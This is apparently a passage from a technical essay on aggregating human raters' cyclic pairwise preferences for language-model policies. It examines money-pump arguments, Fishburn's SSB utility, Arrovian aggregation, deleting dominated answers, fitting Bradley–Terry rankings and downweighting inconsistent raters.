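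This argument is strongest when all three preferences are equally firm. If rater 2 chose a over b 99% of the time but c over a only 55% of the time, the preference for c over a would be the obvious one to doubt, and the preference for a over b should still carry most of its weight.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't justify producing b 20% of the time. On average, b beats c only because of rater 2. Without rater 2, b and c tie, a still beats b, and no von Neumann winner produces b. Anyone who discounts rater 2's preferences because they are circular should also discount the ones that help b. To defend the policy, one has to accept all of rater 2's comparisons and require unanimity only over policies. That defence works only if circular preferences are reasonable, which many philosophers deny.

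### Money pumps

The standard argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who starts with A. This person trades A for C, then C for B, and then pays a small sum to trade B for A. They end up where they started, but with less money. A developer could take rater 2 through the same cycle by proposing policy changes one at a time. Rater 2 would approve replacing a with c, then c with b, then b with a, and might put effort into each review.

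*Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that a person who foresees the standard pump would refuse the first trade, but maintains that other versions work against people who plan ahead. These versions have generally used backward induction, in which the person works out the last choice first, then reasons back to the present. Critics find it implausible that people would keep trusting their own future rationality at points they could reach only by acting irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) avoids this problem by using a sequence of offers in which backward induction always recommends a move that ends the sequence.

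Other critics reject the way the pump presents the choice. Brandl (2018), in *Zero-Sum Games in Social Choice and Game Theory*, points out that the pump offers the person only a few options at a time. If they could at the start choose from all lotteries over the three options, they could pick a favourite and keep it. Brandl also reports Peter Fishburn's objection that the pump "applies transitive thinking to an intransitive world", because it assumes that preferences for money are transitive.

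The reply about lotteries is less convincing for rater 2. Rater 2's favourite lottery gives each answer a probability of 1/3, but it only ties with each of a, b and c. Rater 2 would lose nothing by exchanging it for a, and the money pump could start from there. It could also start after the draw, because rater 2 prefers some other answer to whichever one is drawn.

The money pump doesn't settle what the policy should do. If it shows that rater 2's preferences are irrational, it undermines both the preference for a over b and the objection to the swap. It also doesn't identify which of the three preferences rater 2 should give up.

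### Fishburn's utility for pairs

Fishburn's 1982 theory allows circular preferences but still lets people choose consistently among lotteries. His skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility gives each pair of lotteries a number φ(p,q), and the person prefers p to q when it is positive. We calculate it in the same way as rater 2's view of the swap, with φ(a,b) in place of the margin N_m(a,b). Ordinary expected utility is the special case φ(p,q) = u(p) − u(q), where u(p) is the expected utility of p, and it rules out cycles. The minimax theorem guarantees a favourite lottery here too.

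But a margin measures how often a rater chooses an answer, while φ measures how strongly the rater prefers it. Suppose rater 2's preference for a over b has strength k and the other two preferences have strength 1. The value of the swap to rater 2 is then

0.2 × (0.4k − 1.2)

This is positive when k is greater than 3, in which case all three raters welcome the swap and the old lottery is inefficient even by the standard that concerns lotteries. *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility* (Brandt, 2026) gives an example of this kind of cycle with k = 2, and a rater with that cycle would still object to the swap, by 0.08. The comparison data can't distinguish these cases, because the margin is 1 in all of them. The result about lotteries therefore holds for raters who compare lotteries by average margin, and a developer would have to ask raters about lotteries to find out whether they do.

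*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt, gives a reason to ignore strength. Its version of Arrow's conditions requires the group to respect unanimous preferences, and requires the group's preferences over lotteries on a subset of the answers to depend only on the raters' preferences over those lotteries. If the rule must also treat all raters alike and there are at least four answers, the conditions can hold for a varied range of preferences only if every φ(a,b) is 1, 0 or −1. With at least five answers, the only rule that meets the conditions is to add up these values. This allows Rater 2's circular preferences but rules out preferences of different strengths.

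This rule respects unanimity when it compares two answers. In the three-rater case, the group prefers a to b by the largest possible margin, but its favourite lottery still includes b because the group's preferences are cyclic too. Arrow's condition applies to the group's comparisons, so the rule can satisfy it even when the final choice does not respect unanimity.

How much this matters depends on what the probabilities stand for. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* gives an example in which 100 delegates divide a national budget and their majority preferences over four proposals form a cycle. The paper's rule gives three of the proposals weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and the result is a single budget with 25% for education, 26.7% for transport, 30% for health and 18.3% for the military. None of the original proposals is adopted. With a language model, by contrast, some users receive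 b in full, so the complaint that everyone preferred a is stronger.

Intransitivity over lotteries isn't confined to raters like rater 2. Take a rater who ranks four answers a, b, c, d, and these lotteries from *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*:

- p always produces c.
- q produces a with probability 2/5 and d with probability 3/5.
- r produces b with probability 3/5 and d with probability 2/5.

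By average margin, this rater prefers p to q by 0.2, q to r by 0.04 and r to p by 0.2. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* constructs a group of eight such voters with five answers and an inefficient starting lottery. If each change must harm no voter and help at least one, every series of changes eventually returns to that lottery without reaching an efficient one. So anyone who dismisses rater 2 just for having cyclic preferences should also be wary of judging policies by average margin.

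### Deleting dominated answers

The most direct remedy is to remove every dominated answer and then find the von Neumann winner among the rest. If all raters are strongly transitive, this changes nothing, because the winner already puts no probability on dominated answers. In the three-rater case, the remedy removes b, and since c beats a by 1/3, the policy always produces c.

The policy is now ex-post efficient, but it always produces c, and raters 1 and 2 both prefer b to c. The developer removed b because everyone prefers a, yet the policy never produces a. Even so, the result depends on whether a is among the candidates. Without a, nothing dominates b, which beats c by 1/3, so the policy always produces b. This dependence is awkward for a language model, where the candidates may be a sample of the answers it could have written.

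The developer can soften the remedy by barring the policy from producing b but still testing it against b. The best lottery under this rule produces a with probability 1/5 and c with probability 4/5. It loses to b and to c by 1/15 each, whereas always producing c loses to b by 1/3.

Deletion can also leave a policy that every rater would exchange for one of the deleted answers. Consider an invented case with three raters and five answers:

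- Every rater prefers a to b, and prefers c, d and e to a.
- The raters' rankings of c, d and e form a Condorcet cycle.
- Each rater prefers exactly one of c, d and e to b, and it is a different one for each rater.

Here a dominates b, while c, d and e all dominate a. Deleting a and b together leaves c, d and e with probability 1/3 each. But each rater prefers b to two of these three answers, so they all prefer a policy that always produces b, by a margin of 1/3. The order of deletion matters. If the developer removes a first, nothing dominates b, and b beats each remaining answer by 1/3, so the policy always produces b. With strongly transitive raters, the order would make no difference, because any answer that dominates a also dominates b.

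If all the raters share one cycle, deletion removes every answer, so the developer needs a fallback. Aziz and colleagues describe one for a weaker kind of efficiency, which keeps the smallest set of answers that every rater likes at least as much as everything outside it. If everyone shares the cycle over a, b and c and puts all three above d, this rule removes only d. But it would remove nothing in the three-rater case, because no smaller set qualifies. A developer who wants to exclude b in that case would need one rule for ordinary cases and another for when every answer is dominated.

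Strict unanimity is also hard to detect. If 100 raters all prefer a to b but each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, one label from each rater will show full agreement only 0.6% of the time. So the developer has to decide how much apparent disagreement to ignore.

### Asking for rankings or fitting them

A developer could instead ask raters to rank the answers, perhaps only when their comparisons form a cycle. Rater 2 then has to give up at least one preference. If rater 2 gives up only one, there are three possible rankings.

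| Rater 2's ranking | Preference given up | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | c over a | Always a |
| c, a, b | b over c | Always c |
| b, c, a | a over b | Each answer a third of the time |

All three policies are ex-post efficient. In the last case b's probability rises from 20% to 33%, but a no longer dominates b, because rater 2 now ranks b first. The ranking is useful new information if rater 2 was careless, but if rater 2 has no settled ranking, the wording of the question or the order of the answers may determine the policy. Ranking many long answers is also laborious.

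Fitting a transitive model to each rater's comparisons takes no extra effort from raters. A Bradley–Terry model gives rater 2's three answers equal rewards, since each wins once and loses once. If raters 1 and 3 keep their rankings, the average margins become 2/3 for a over b and 0 for the other pairs, so no winner produces b. But because the model treats rater 2 as indifferent between a and c, these now tie even though two of the three raters prefer c, and choosing between them requires another criterion. A fitted reward can also reverse a rater's preference, as in the earlier example with three z answers. The efficiency guarantee then applies only to the fitted preferences, so the policy can still produce an answer when all the raters prefer a particular alternative.

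### Giving cyclic raters less weight

The developer could also keep rater 2's comparisons but count them less. If rater 2 has weight w and the others have weight 1, the winner gives b a probability of w / (2 + 3w). This is 20% at full weight, 14% at half weight and 4% at a tenth, and it reaches zero only when rater 2 has zero weight.

In a less evenly divided group, a small reduction can be enough. In the earlier group, 451 raters rank a > b > c, 499 rank c > a > b, and 50 are circular, which gives b a probability of 8.9%. Reducing the circular raters' weight from 1 to 0.95 lets c beat both other answers, so b's probability falls to zero. Any reduction that leaves every rater with some weight preserves efficiency over lotteries.

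If a rater with cyclic preferences gets less weight on every comparison, their firm and consistent preferences count for less too. A rater may also produce cycles by making mistakes on difficult pairs, so the penalty could most affect people who judged the hardest pairs. Raters who know about the penalty could avoid it by reporting a ranking they don't hold. Zhong and colleagues assume that raters don't answer strategically, so their guarantees would not cover a scheme that encouraged them to.
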